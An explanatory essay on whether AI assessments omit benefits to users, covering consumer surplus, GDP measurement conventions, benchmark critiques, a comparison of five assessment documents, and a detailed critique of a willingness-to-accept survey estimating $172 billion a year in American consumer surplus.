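# Do AI evaluations leave out the benefits of AI use, and how can those benefits be measured?

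## What a benefit to users is, and why it leaves few traces in official figures

Developers, governments and academics regularly publish benchmark scores, safety reports and audits of AI models. Critics say these cover what a model can do and what harm it may cause, but leave out what ordinary people gain from using it. The complaint mostly concerns generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which produce text, code or images on request and which many people use for free. Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on what counts as a benefit to users. National statistics don't report that benefit because of the way economists chose to count production, long before chatbots existed.

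### One letter, in dollars

Suppose a tenant needs a formal letter to get a deposit back. Without AI, the tenant would buy a template for $30 and spend an hour adapting it. A free chatbot produces a usable letter almost at once. The tenant values an hour of free time at $20 and having the letter at $120.

Consumer surplus is the monetary value of a good to its users beyond what they pay for it. With the template, the tenant gains $70, which is $120 minus the $30 price and an hour valued at $20. With the chatbot, the tenant keeps the whole $120. The $50 difference is the welfare gain, the improvement in the tenant's position expressed in money.

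| | Price paid | Own time, in money | Tenant's surplus | Spending that enters GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | $30 | $20 | $70 | $30 |
| Free chatbot | $0 | $0 | $120 | $0 |
| Change | −$30 | −$20 | +$50 | −$30 |

The $50 rests on an assumption about what the tenant would have done without the AI tool, which economists call the counterfactual. If a tenants' association gives away an equally good template, the chatbot saves only the hour, and the gain shrinks to $20. If the tenant would have given up and written nothing, the gain is $120. The same letter from the same model can therefore be worth very different amounts to different people. The number of rival tools matters too, since losing one chatbot costs little while three others remain free. Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis, two economists who study digital goods, saw this pattern before chatbots arrived. People wanted more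 money to give up a whole category of digital goods than the individual applications in it added up to, according to the University of Cambridge's summary of their article *How Should We Measure the Digital Economy?*

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get a good. The tenant's WTP for the chatbot's help is $50, as long as the template is on sale. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to give up a good they already have. In the simplest theory, the tenant's WTA is also $50. In practice, people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, partly because their budget limits what they can pay but not what they can ask. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) treats that gap as well established and uses WTA because the people surveyed already had access to the tools.

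The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that WTA for a paid service already accounts for the price, because someone who gives up a subscription also stops paying for it. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and would want $35 a month to go without the tool has a surplus of $35 a month, so the tool's total value to them is $55 a month.

The tenant's $50 is not all a gain to society. The seller loses nearly all of the $30 the tenant saves, because a digital template costs almost nothing to copy, so the only clear net gain is the hour. Someone also has to pay for the computing. Consumer surplus leaves out the seller's loss and all other external costs and benefits, meaning the effects of someone's AI use on other people.

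### Why GDP misses it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, measured by their prices. Governments compile it under an international rulebook, the System of National Accounts, which values a commercial firm's output at its price. *Digitalisation*, a draft United Nations chapter for the rulebook's 2025 revision, states that the price of a free product is therefore zero. As a result, the tenant's letter adds nothing to recorded household spending.

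A separate rule excludes the hour. Adapting a template for oneself is home production, meaning unpaid useful work for one's own household, such as filing taxes or planning a trip. The rulebook keeps services that households produce for their own use outside its "production boundary", with an exception for owner-occupied housing. *Treatment of "Free" Digital Products in the "Core" National Accounts* (Reinsdorf and Ribarsky), a guidance note for the revision, cites the reason for this exclusion, which is that large imputed flows of this kind would obscure what is happening in markets and make the accounts less useful for studying things like inflation. Simon Kuznets, a founder of national income accounting, warned in 1934 that national income is a poor guide to a nation's welfare. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2022) opens with that warning and proposes extending GDP to include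 the consumer surplus from new and free goods.

So the tenant gains $50 while recorded spending on letters falls by $30. GDP need not fall by the same amount. If the tenant spends the $30 on dinner instead of a letter template, GDP stays the same. Either way, it doesn't include the $50 gain. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect this to happen on a larger scale as chatbots take over some medical triage and speed up legal services, so that people get equal or better results from fewer recorded transactions. They use an existing term for this, "output-saving technical change", and allow that total output may eventually rise as the rest of the economy adjusts.

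Reinsdorf and Ribarsky defend the existing figures by arguing that free products already enter GDP indirectly. A software firm recovers the cost of its free basic version through the price of its premium version, and a platform funded by advertising recovers its costs from advertisers, who pass them on to shoppers. As evidence, they note that firms with free products usually make an operating profit, which would be odd if much of their output were uncounted. They concede that costs are recovered with a lag when a firm gives its product away to build a user base, but they expect the profits of older platforms to offset the losses of young ones across the economy.

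This seems right as an account of production, but it concerns the cost of supplying the free chatbot, which has no particular connection to the tenant's $50. The two sides are mostly answering different questions, though they come closest on price indexes. Reinsdorf and Ribarsky suggest that when a free service replaces a priced one of similar quality, statisticians could treat the change as a price cut, which would raise inflation-adjusted consumption. For the tenant, this would count the $30 but not the hour. The method also needs an earlier price, which a new kind of service that was always free doesn't have. For such services, they note, researchers have instead used experiments to find out what users would want in return for giving them up.

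When users pay for AI, official figures record only the price. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 25.5% of American users had a paid subscription. Many others get AI as a feature that a software company has added to an existing product without raising the price. Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that price statistics for software are often too coarse to capture such an improvement. The article also lists harms that go unrecorded, including new openings for cyberattack, lost privacy and the erosion of creators' intellectual property, so the gap in the figures does not prove that there is a hidden net gain.

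Productivity figures have the same problems, because productivity is output divided by hours or other inputs. If statisticians do not count an output, a better way of producing it cannot raise measured productivity, and they do not count unpaid hours at home at all. Productivity figures can also miss gains in paid work. In a representative survey of Korean workers, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time workers saved with AI and the change in their output. Workers spent the saved time mainly on leisure on the job and on other tasks. An employee who finishes a report early and takes a longer break is better off, but their output per working day is unchanged.

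In *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis uses the distinction between production and welfare to explain why hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots so fast while some economists forecast only slight effects on productivity. This explanation is plausible, but fast adoption of something free shows only that people get some value from it, which could be fifty cents a month or fifty dollars.

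The revised rulebook is unlikely to close the gap soon. The UN adopted it in June 2025, and countries will take several years to implement it. Diane Coyle, interviewed for the Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP*, had hoped for more and called the change "very incremental". The draft chapter on digitalisation does describe an optional extended account for the free services of online platforms, which would supplement GDP without changing the headline figure.

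### A few dollars a month, many times over

Suppose AI tools are worth $5 a month to each of 100 million people, or $6 billion a year in total. That number of users is realistic for the United States alone, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues count about 115 million between the ages of 18 and 64. The gain would be about 0.02% of a roughly $30 trillion economy, too small to notice among routine revisions to GDP even if statisticians tried to include it. No user would think $5 a month worth reporting. A fraud that took $100,000 from each of 60,000 people would cost the same $6 billion, but it would produce police reports, lawsuits and newspaper stories. An assessment of AI based on collecting incidents would therefore include the fraud but not the gain.

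Multiplying by the number of users also multiplies any error. If a survey question leads people to overstate their monthly value by $2, the total for 100 million users rises by $2.4 billion a year. The choice of method can therefore matter as much as the size of the benefit when interpreting totals such as the $172 billion a year that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate for American users. An average can also mislead about who gains, since an average of $5 could mean that every user gains $5, or that one in ten gains $50 and the rest gain nothing.

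### How much of the value innovators keep

AI companies' revenue is much easier to find than their users' surplus, but it may be a poor measure of that surplus because firms that introduce a new technology can capture only a small share of its value. In a 2004 working paper, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that share at about 2.2% for American non-farm business between 1948 and 2001, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004).

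Nordhaus reached this figure by modelling the whole business sector rather than adding up individual inventions. The model concerns "Schumpeterian profits", which a firm earns by innovating, above the normal return on investment and risk. Their size depends on how fast innovation raises productivity, what share of the gain the innovator captures in the first year, and how quickly that share shrinks as patents expire and rivals copy. Nordhaus estimated that the innovator captures 7% in the first year and that this share shrinks by 20% a year. If an innovation is permanently worth $100 a year to society, the innovator collects $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth. The low estimate also fits a fact that had puzzled economists, that American corporations earned about 5.9% a year after tax on their capital, close to what the capital cost them.

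A revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the value their innovations create. *It's tough turning ideas into gold* (Harford, 2015) reports that fraction as 3.7%. Writers on AI usually round these numbers to "about 3%".

People often read too much into this result. The 97% went to everyone other than the innovator, including competing firms that copied the idea, so Harford's "mostly to consumers" is safer than the split in Collis's slides, which give 97% to consumers and 3% to firms. Nordhaus worked from measured productivity growth, so much of the gain was already visible in official data, typically as lower prices, and the 97% is not an estimate of what GDP misses. The figure is also an average over half a century of very different industries. A drug maker with a strong patent can keep a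 large part of the value it creates, while people who improve weather forecasting earn almost nothing from it because the knowledge is public. Data ending in 2001 can't settle where in that range AI companies will fall. The estimate does support the general caution that a technology's sales can be a small fraction of its worth.

### What an assessment can record

A capability test of the tenant's chatbot might show that it answers 90% of exam questions on tenancy law correctly. Researchers studying harm might look for letters that cite a repealed statute and lose people their deposits, or for swindlers who use the chatbot to write fake leases. Researchers could also have volunteers draft letters with and without the chatbot and find that it saves them an hour. That hour is a potential benefit, a gain the chatbot could provide. A realised benefit is one that users have already had. To establish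 it, researchers must find out how many tenants used the chatbot, whether their letters worked, and what those tenants would otherwise have done.

A model's capability, how much it is used and how much it benefits users can differ widely. A model can top every benchmark and help hardly anyone, because few people know of it or because those who do already had a good lawyer. Putting a modest model in a popular phone can do a great deal of good, even if the model has no new capability. Usage figures alone don't establish the benefit either, because counting a million letters drafted for tenants doesn't measure how the tenants would have fared without the letters.

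Researchers have four main ways of measuring realised benefits. They can ask people in surveys what they would pay for a tool or accept to give it up (stated preference). They can infer a value from what people buy or do (revealed preference). They can measure the time that users save, find out how that time is used, and put a price on the hours. Or they can run experiments on access. In a deactivation experiment, for instance, they pay randomly chosen users to go without a service and compare them with the rest.

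## Checking whether an AI assessment counts benefits

People who complain that AI assessments leave out benefits don't agree on what to add. Some want to test models on everyday tasks, while others prefer ambitious ones such as designing antibiotics. Hardly anyone asks for evidence that people who write letters with a chatbot get their deposits back more often, which is what would matter most to the tenant in the earlier example.

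### What the critics want

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks hard tests give a skewed picture of AI progress. In *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, a July 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he notes that many evaluators seek out difficult problems, such as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, whereas ordinary users mostly want help with easy ones, like getting standard legal advice, doing homework, planning a trip or changing a recipe. Cowen proposes scoring models on this "consumption basket", much like the basket of typical purchases that statisticians use to track living standards. He would weight each use by the time people spend on it or, preferably, by what they would pay for it.

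Some invented numbers show how much the choice can matter:

| | Weight in basket | Old model | Current model | Future model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes and travel plans | 60% | 50 | 95 | 96 |
| Legal advice | 30% | 40 | 90 | 92 |
| Competition mathematics | 10% | 5 | 40 | 90 |
| Weighted score | | 42.5 | 88 | 94.2 |

An evaluator who looked only at mathematics would see gains of 35 and then 50 points, so progress would seem to be speeding up. On the basket, the gains are 45.5 and then 6.2 points. Cowen expects roughly this pattern. He thinks everyday usefulness has risen much faster than the hard tests suggest but will soon level off, because legal advice that is already correct can't get much better.

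Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading systems have since reached gold-medal standard on Olympiad questions. This doesn't weaken Cowen's argument, which allows for evaluators finding ever harder problems. Cowen also doesn't want them to stop doing so.

Choosing the weights is the difficult part. If uses are weighted by time spent, legal advice loses nine-tenths of its weight when a better model settles legal questions in two minutes instead of twenty, even though the people asking them are better off. Weighting by willingness to pay avoids this, but it requires knowing what each use is worth to people, and the assessments lack that information.

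Kevin Frazier, a law professor and fellow at Texas Law, proposes a public benchmark of hard, socially useful tasks in *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI*, an essay published the same month in The Regulatory Review. The title refers to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. Frazier argues that such tests mostly show AI's technical power and danger. In the proposed benchmark, a model might have to detect early diabetic eye disease from retinal scans with over 95% accuracy, design three new antibiotics within a year, or predict local flash floods six hours ahead. An independent consortium would choose the tasks and keep updating them, partly to stop developers from training for the test.

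Nearly all of Frazier's examples are potential benefits. A model that reads scans accurately saves sight only when a clinic uses it on patients whose disease would otherwise have gone unnoticed. One example, learning plans that raise results by two grade levels on average, is closer to a realised benefit because someone would have to try the plans on actual pupils to measure the gain.

Frazier also hopes that the exam will provide "a more balanced and hopeful counter-narrative". But if the organisers pick tasks in order to generate good news, the results will be weak evidence of how beneficial AI is. Frazier also gives a better reason for the exam, which is that AI companies compete fiercely on benchmarks, so a benchmark of useful tasks could redirect some of their effort to such tasks.

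BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, explains that developers can turn a test's scoring rules into a reward signal for training, so whoever builds a good test has done most of the work of building a training task. It also reports that about half of the evaluations in model cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, measure general capabilities such as coding and writing, and the other half measure dangerous ones such as help with bioweapons. BlueDot doesn't list the cards or explain how it counted, so "about half" is best read as an impression. It wants to add tests of how well models help with safety research, cyber defence, pandemic preparedness and fact-checking. These rather specialised tests could matter a great deal, but they would measure little of what an ordinary user gains.

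### Which common uses lack a test

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared AI benchmarks with how people use AI, a comparison that the other critics only sketch. They started with data from a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers, took the tasks for which ChatGPT could halve the time needed, and grouped them into six common uses. They then checked the six uses against more than four million prompts to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which Anthropic had matched to a US database of occupational tasks. The 100 most frequent tasks accounted for just over half of the prompts, and all 100 fitted at least one of the six uses. Finally, Miller and Tang collected about twenty benchmarks from seven developers' release notes and assigned each to the use it most directly tests.

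| Use | Example | Share of frequent tasks, weighted by use | Benchmarks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | Write optimised code | 65.1% | In release notes |
| Reviewing work | Check an email for tone | 58.9% | None |
| Generation | Write a web page for a bakery | 25.5% | Only after a wider search |
| Information retrieval | Find the price of mangoes | 16.6% | In release notes |
| Summarisation | Condense an author's argument | 16.6% | In release notes |
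| Data structuring | Reformat a reference list | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several uses. This overlap also makes the gap for reviewing work look bigger than it probably is. Miller and Tang count correcting errors in existing software as both technical assistance and reviewing work, but they list SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, only under technical assistance. Some of the 58.9% counted as untested is therefore tested. Both of their data sources cover tasks from people's jobs, so the comparison barely includes home production, such as recipes and holidays, and may miss gaps there.

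They also found that almost none of the benchmarks measure the time or effort a user saves, and this finding doesn't depend on how they sorted the tasks. One mathematics benchmark records how long a model takes to answer, but a fast answer may save the user nothing if it takes half an hour to check. Newer benchmarks such as LifeVal and ImpactBench are meant to measure users' benefits more directly.

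Harm evaluations have a similar weakness. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it. A test of whether a model could explain how to make a pathogen measures a potential harm, just as a drafting test measures, at most, a potential benefit. Critics who contrast the many tests for danger with the lack of evidence on realised benefits are therefore partly comparing potential harms with realised benefits. A fairer criticism is that evaluators have looked for potential harms more systematically than for potential benefits, and have rarely checked whether either occurs in daily life.

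### A way to sort the measures

For any given assessment, the complaint can be checked in three steps:

1. List the measures, meaning the results that the assessment reports or requires. A sentence about AI's promise in medicine is not a measure.
2. Sort them into capability, harm, potential benefit and realised benefit.
3. Read the stated purpose, and ask whether readers could make the decision that the assessment is supposed to inform without the missing column.

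If the tenant's chatbot saves volunteers an hour in a trial, that is still a potential benefit, while extra deposits that actual tenants recover are a realised benefit.

Most disagreements will concern the line between capability and potential benefit. A developer could argue that every coding test measures a benefit, since people want code. It seems more useful to require that a measure of potential benefit identify who would gain and compare the result with what they have now. Otherwise the potential benefit column repeats the capability column. One reason to keep the two separate is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap": results on tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. OpenAI added a similar caution about risk to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that the absence of observed failures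 does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A high score also does not establish that a model is useful across settings.

Numbers of users and sales figures belong in none of the four columns, though they help in calculating a realised benefit.

The third step has a loophole, because authors write their own statements of purpose and could define the purpose narrowly enough to excuse almost any omission. It therefore also helps to check who uses the document. If a ministry bans a product because of a report that covers only risks, the ministry's decision is at fault, even if the report fulfilled its stated purpose.

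### Five documents compared

More than 100 experts guided the Safety Report, a review of the science. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's HAI institute, collects statistics on AI, and its economy chapter is the relevant part here. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a developer's own account of a new model.

The last two documents set out what organisations should assess. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) is memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for US federal agencies.

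| Document | Capability | Harm | Potential benefit | Realised benefit | Does the purpose need what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) | One chapter | One chapter, eight kinds of risk | Brief mention | No chapter | No |
| AI Index, economy chapter (Stanford HAI) | Left to another chapter | Fewer jobs for young developers | Productivity gains in specific tasks | Consumer surplus of $172 billion a year | Nothing major missing |
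| System card (Anthropic) | Coding, knowledge work, science | Misuse and misalignment | Implied by capabilities | Outside the usual subject of such cards | Mostly no |
| Risk framework (NIST) | Yes | Yes, in most detail | Yes | Indirectly | Yes, once a system is in use |
| Memo M-25-21 (OMB) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for high-impact uses | No explicit requirement | Yes |

The AI Index counts benefits, which disproves the claim that all AI assessments leave them out. It says that investment, revenue and computing costs show what AI is worth to companies but not to users, and it fills this gap with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate of consumer surplus. The same chapter also reports harms, such as a fall of nearly 20% since 2024 in the employment of software developers aged 22 to 25.

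The critics could still object that the estimate gets only one page, at the end of a fifteen-page section on investment and infrastructure. It also rests on a single research project, whereas the editors could draw on years of data for investment. But the editors hardly hid the estimate, since they put it among the chapter's ten or so highlights.

The chapter also shows why analysts need to be careful when they use adoption figures to estimate benefits. It reports American adoption of generative AI as 28.3% in an international ranking and as 56% of adults in the discussion of consumer surplus. The two figures presumably come from different definitions or data, but multiplying each by the same value per user would give totals that differ by a factor of about two.

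### Why a risk report can leave benefits out

The complaint that AI assessments leave out benefits is much weaker against the Safety Report. The report says it focuses on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It adds that AI "can also deliver significant benefits" and names healthcare, scientific research and education as fields where it already helps. The 2026 edition also drops several harms that the previous one covered, including bias, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright problems, so its account of harms is incomplete too.

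Medicine has long used different sources of evidence for harms and benefits. Weidinger and colleagues describe how an American database of adverse events after vaccination helped to reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccines. This led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. Clinical trials measured the infections that vaccines prevented, so the database was not biased for leaving them out. Officials needed both kinds of evidence to decide on a dose.

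Officials making decisions about AI often lack evidence about its benefits. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share of them show signs of greater loneliness and less social engagement. Those findings belong in a report on risk, but a government considering restrictions on the apps would also need to know what the other users get out of them, and whether the lonelier users would have been lonely anyway. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't need to weigh the apps' benefits against their harms, but a government that acts on its findings does.

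System cards have a similarly limited purpose. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of them, describes them in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) as accounts of a model's key safety, alignment and welfare properties, where "welfare" means the model's own welfare. Benefits still matter for one decision the cards cover, which is how strict to make the safeguards. Anthropic released one model in two forms, and the version for general use has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. These fields are "dual-use", meaning the same answer may help an attacker or a hospital's security team. To judge whether a safeguard is too strict, readers need to know what legitimate users lose because of it.

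Defenders of risk-focused assessments can also point out that developers have a strong commercial reason to show benefits themselves. For instance, Anthropic included feedback from early customers in its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 and referred readers to the system card for tests of safety and capabilities. If companies already pay to advertise the benefits, public and charitable money may do more good if it is spent on finding the harms that companies would rather not discuss.

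This is a good argument about who should pay for what, but advertising can't replace measurement. Early customers are not a random sample of users, and a company gains little by publishing the views of people who found its product useless. Testimonials rarely show what the customer would have done without the product. Companies also have the least commercial reason to document small gains for people who use a chatbot for free, since they earn little from proving that a tenant saved an hour.

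Another reason to search harder for harms is that harm to third parties does not reduce demand. When a tenant returns to a chatbot that wrote them a good letter, the repeated use is at least a hint of a benefit. But a swindler who got a convincing fake lease may return too, and the victim's loss appears nowhere in the chatbot's usage or sales. A survey that asked users how much money they would accept to give up the chatbot would even count the swindler's gain as consumer surplus, so somebody has to look for the victims separately.

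But the same reasoning applies to benefits for third parties. Families who escape a flood because the local authority used an AI forecast may never have opened a chatbot, so their gain won't show up in demand either. Frazier's proposed exam is better suited to capturing these benefits than Cowen's basket, since antibiotics and flood warnings help many people who would never be in a survey of AI users. The argument about third parties therefore justifies special attention to all external effects, good and bad, but it doesn't justify ignoring effects on users, who can also misjudge their own interests. Stanford HAI, for instance, mentions recent evidence that relying heavily on AI may slow people's learning of skills, which a satisfied user might not notice for years.

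### Where the charge holds

The charge that evaluations leave out benefits is most convincing when an organisation adopts AI for its benefits and then checks only for harm. NIST's framework partly avoids this. It has four parts, GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. In MAP, an organisation works out what a system is for and whom it may affect, and this explicitly includes benefits. Under MAP 3.1 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations should examine and document a system's "potential benefits". Under MAP 5.1, they should also document the likelihood and size of each impact, beneficial or harmful. The accompanying NIST playbook suggests considering solutions without AI, which is a start on estimating what would happen without the system.

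NIST's framework treats benefits and costs less evenly once a system is running. Its item on costs, MAP 3.2, includes those from "expected or realized" errors, while the item on benefits mentions only potential ones. Under MEASURE, organisations choose metrics for the risks they identified under MAP, starting with the most significant, but no equivalent step covers benefits. Yet under MANAGE they must determine whether the system achieves its intended purposes, and they should have ways to "sustain the value" of systems in use. An organisation could measure benefits as part of a system's performance, which MEASURE does cover. But if it follows the wording closely, it may have detailed figures on risks and only its original hopes for benefits when it decides whether the system achieves its purposes.

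NIST is now revising the framework and could correct the gap in measuring benefits. The White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but those instructions don't address this gap.

OMB's memo gives agencies a stronger obligation to count benefits, because its purpose is to speed up the use of AI in government and it encourages agencies to choose what brings "the best value to taxpayers". Its requirements are also stricter than NIST's, but only for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must write an impact assessment that includes the expected benefit, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis, "as compared to existing agency processes". An agency that wants AI to help decide disability claims, for example, has to explain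 why this would be better than the way it decides them today, whereas most benchmarks don't compare AI with what would happen without it.

The memo requires agencies to monitor deployed AI systems for adverse impacts. They must also update their impact assessments periodically, and their chief AI officers must set up processes to evaluate how effective high-impact systems are. An agency could use these updates or evaluations to record realised benefits, but the memo doesn't require it to compare those benefits with the ones it promised.

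The public inventory of AI uses that agencies publish each year has the same gap. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes a free-text field for the "expected benefits and positive outcomes" for the agency's mission or the public, but no field for benefits achieved, although the inventory covers systems in operation and systems that agencies have retired. The entry for a retired system might therefore describe only the benefits the agency expected, even if the system produced none.

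Agencies don't have to supply even that for the most ordinary uses. The guidance lists twenty common uses, including drafting documents, summarising long reports, writing code and planning travel routes. Unless a use is high-impact, an agency may confirm that it has it without writing a separate entry. OMB considers it impractical to report on such common tools individually, and it is probably right, since the paperwork could easily cost more than a single use is worth. But these uses are the government's equivalent of Cowen's basket, with small gains spread over very many employees, and the inventory will contain almost no information about them.

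## Asking users what they would accept to give up AI

The $172 billion figure in Stanford HAI's highlights comes from one yes-or-no question in an online survey. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about 2,000 American users of generative AI whether they would give up tools like ChatGPT and Gemini for one month, "starting tomorrow morning", in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. No money changed hands and nobody lost access, so the answers are stated preferences.

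Most people have never sold their access to a chatbot and would struggle to name a price for it. A take-it-or-leave-it offer is easier to answer because it resembles deciding whether to buy something in a shop. But each answer gives little information, since someone who turns down $50 might accept $51 or hold out for $5,000. Because the offers are random, the people offered $20 should resemble the people offered $200. The share of people refusing each of the seven amounts therefore gives the researchers a point on a demand curve for AI.

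### From yes or no to $172 billion

To fill in the curve between those points, the researchers fitted a logit model, a standard formula for yes-or-no choices:

Pr(accept) = Λ(α + β ln p), where Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the offer in dollars, and the logistic function Λ turns any number into a probability. The fitted number α reflects how willing people are to accept in general, and β reflects how much a bigger offer affects their willingness. Because the formula uses the logarithm of p, doubling an offer multiplies the odds of acceptance by the same factor whether the offer starts at $10 or $100.

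The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept. Since Λ(0) is one half, this is the offer p at which α + β ln p = 0, so the median is exp(−α/β).

The mean takes one more step. A user whose WTA is $50 would refuse every offer below $50, and so counts among the refusers for each of the first fifty dollars. If one adds up the share of refusers dollar by dollar, starting from zero, the sum is therefore the average WTA. On a graph, this is the area under the demand curve:

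Mean WTA = ∫ [1 − Λ(α + β ln p)] dp, from p = 0 to p = 500

The researchers stop at $500 because that was the most they offered anyone. They then multiply the mean by the number of users and by 12 months. For March 2026, this gives $124.50 × 115.33 million × 12, or $172.3 billion.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents after data cleaning | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
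| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Share of adults using generative AI | 48% | 56% |
| Users | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The share of adults who use AI comes from a separate survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming.

After a third survey wave in July 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported on their tracking web page that the surplus was $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier. The mean valuation per user had fallen slightly since March, so all the growth in the surplus since then came from new users. That fall may be noise, since a rough calculation from the sample size suggests that chance alone could move the mean by about $10 in either direction.

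In a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) gave an older estimate of $97 billion for Americans' consumer surplus from AI in 2024. They compared it with roughly $7 billion in American revenue from the generative AI products of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, according to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*. The blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes the calculation as $98 a month times 82 million users times 12 months.

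The $98 is the same as the mean from the July 2025 wave, so the 2024 estimate appears to combine valuations from mid-2025 with a user count from late 2024. If so, the rise from $97 billion to $116 billion comes only from counting more users and doesn't show whether AI became more valuable to each of them. Valuations in 2024 may well have been much lower. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 502 people in December 2024 and found a median of $0.52 a month.

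### Why the mean is eleven times the median

If five users would accept $1, $3, $11, $100 and $500 to give up AI for a month, the mean would be $123 and the median $11, close to the survey's results. If AI tools disappeared for a month, it would take $615 to compensate all five. Five times the median is $55, which would leave two of them badly short.

So the mean is the right number for calculating a total, while the median describes the typical user. For example, half of American users would go without AI for a month for less than the price of a cinema ticket. Multiplying the median by the number of users gives about $16 billion a year. That is what total surplus would be if every user valued AI as much as the median user does, not a cautious estimate of the actual total.

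However, the mean is unreliable if the highest answers are wrong. If the user in the example who asked for $500 had misread the question and would really accept $5, the mean would drop from $123 to $24, while the median would fall only from $11 to $5. With thousands of respondents, the median would barely move. The mean's sensitivity to high answers matters for the AI estimate because its demand curve is so flat at the top.

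### How much depends on the $500 cap

The published mean and median are enough to calculate the shape of the fitted curve, and from that the total under other caps, though the paper does not do this. A median of $11.48 and a capped mean of $124.50 imply that the curve's shape parameter, β, is about 0.41, close to the value of about 0.42 implied by the price effect in the paper's regression table. The share of users who refuse an offer of p dollars is then 1 / (1 + (p / 11.48)^0.41).

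A β of 0.41 means that the share of users who would give up AI rises slowly with the amount offered. About 27% would accept $1, 49% would accept $10 and 71% would accept $100. Raising the offer from $100 to $500 would persuade only about another 12% of users.

| Highest valuation counted | Mean WTA per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 (the paper's choice) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
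| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |
| No limit | Infinite | Infinite |

The last row follows from the formula. At high offers, the share of refusers shrinks roughly in proportion to p^(−0.41), and the area under such a curve grows without limit unless β is greater than 1. No user's access to a chatbot is worth an infinite amount, so the formula must stop describing people properly somewhere above $500, but a survey with no offers above $500 can't be used to find where.

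The upper part of the curve is uncertain, even below the $500 cap. Nearly half of the $172 billion comes from the stretch between $200 and $500, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed only at its two ends, with roughly 270 respondents at each. They call the cap conservative because counting valuations above $500 would raise the total. That is true for a given curve, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about the curve.

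The paper also reports that 12% of respondents rejected $500, whereas the curve implied by its mean and median puts that share at about 18%. With some 270 people, a result of 12% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance doesn't easily explain the gap. If the curve is right at $200 but the true share at $500 is 12%, the total should be about $9 to $15 billion lower. A steeper curve would also leave less value above the cap than the table suggests.

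People who would refuse any sum can also inflate the estimate. They might dislike the idea of being paid to give something up, suspect a trick, or click "No" without thinking. If 3% of respondents did this, and each was counted as valuing AI at the full $500 a month, together they would add about $15 to the mean and $21 billion to the annual total. Over 99% of respondents passed a question that told them which answer to select, and nobody claimed to use an AI tool that the researchers had made up. These checks catch careless clicking but not a refusal on principle.

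The team knew about this weakness long before it studied AI. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) pointed out that random noise hardly affects the median, but a few people with extreme valuations "can have undue influence" on the whole demand curve. They therefore mostly reported medians. But the later AI work needed a total, which a median can't give.

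### Numbers that don't line up

Some smaller inconsistencies in the AI paper affect the growth figures more than the level. The 2025 median is about $3.40 in the abstract and main table but $2.27 in two passages of the text. The median rose more than threefold by March 2026 if the first figure is right, and fivefold if the second is. The growth in the number of users is 21% in the text but 17% when calculated from the user counts in the table.

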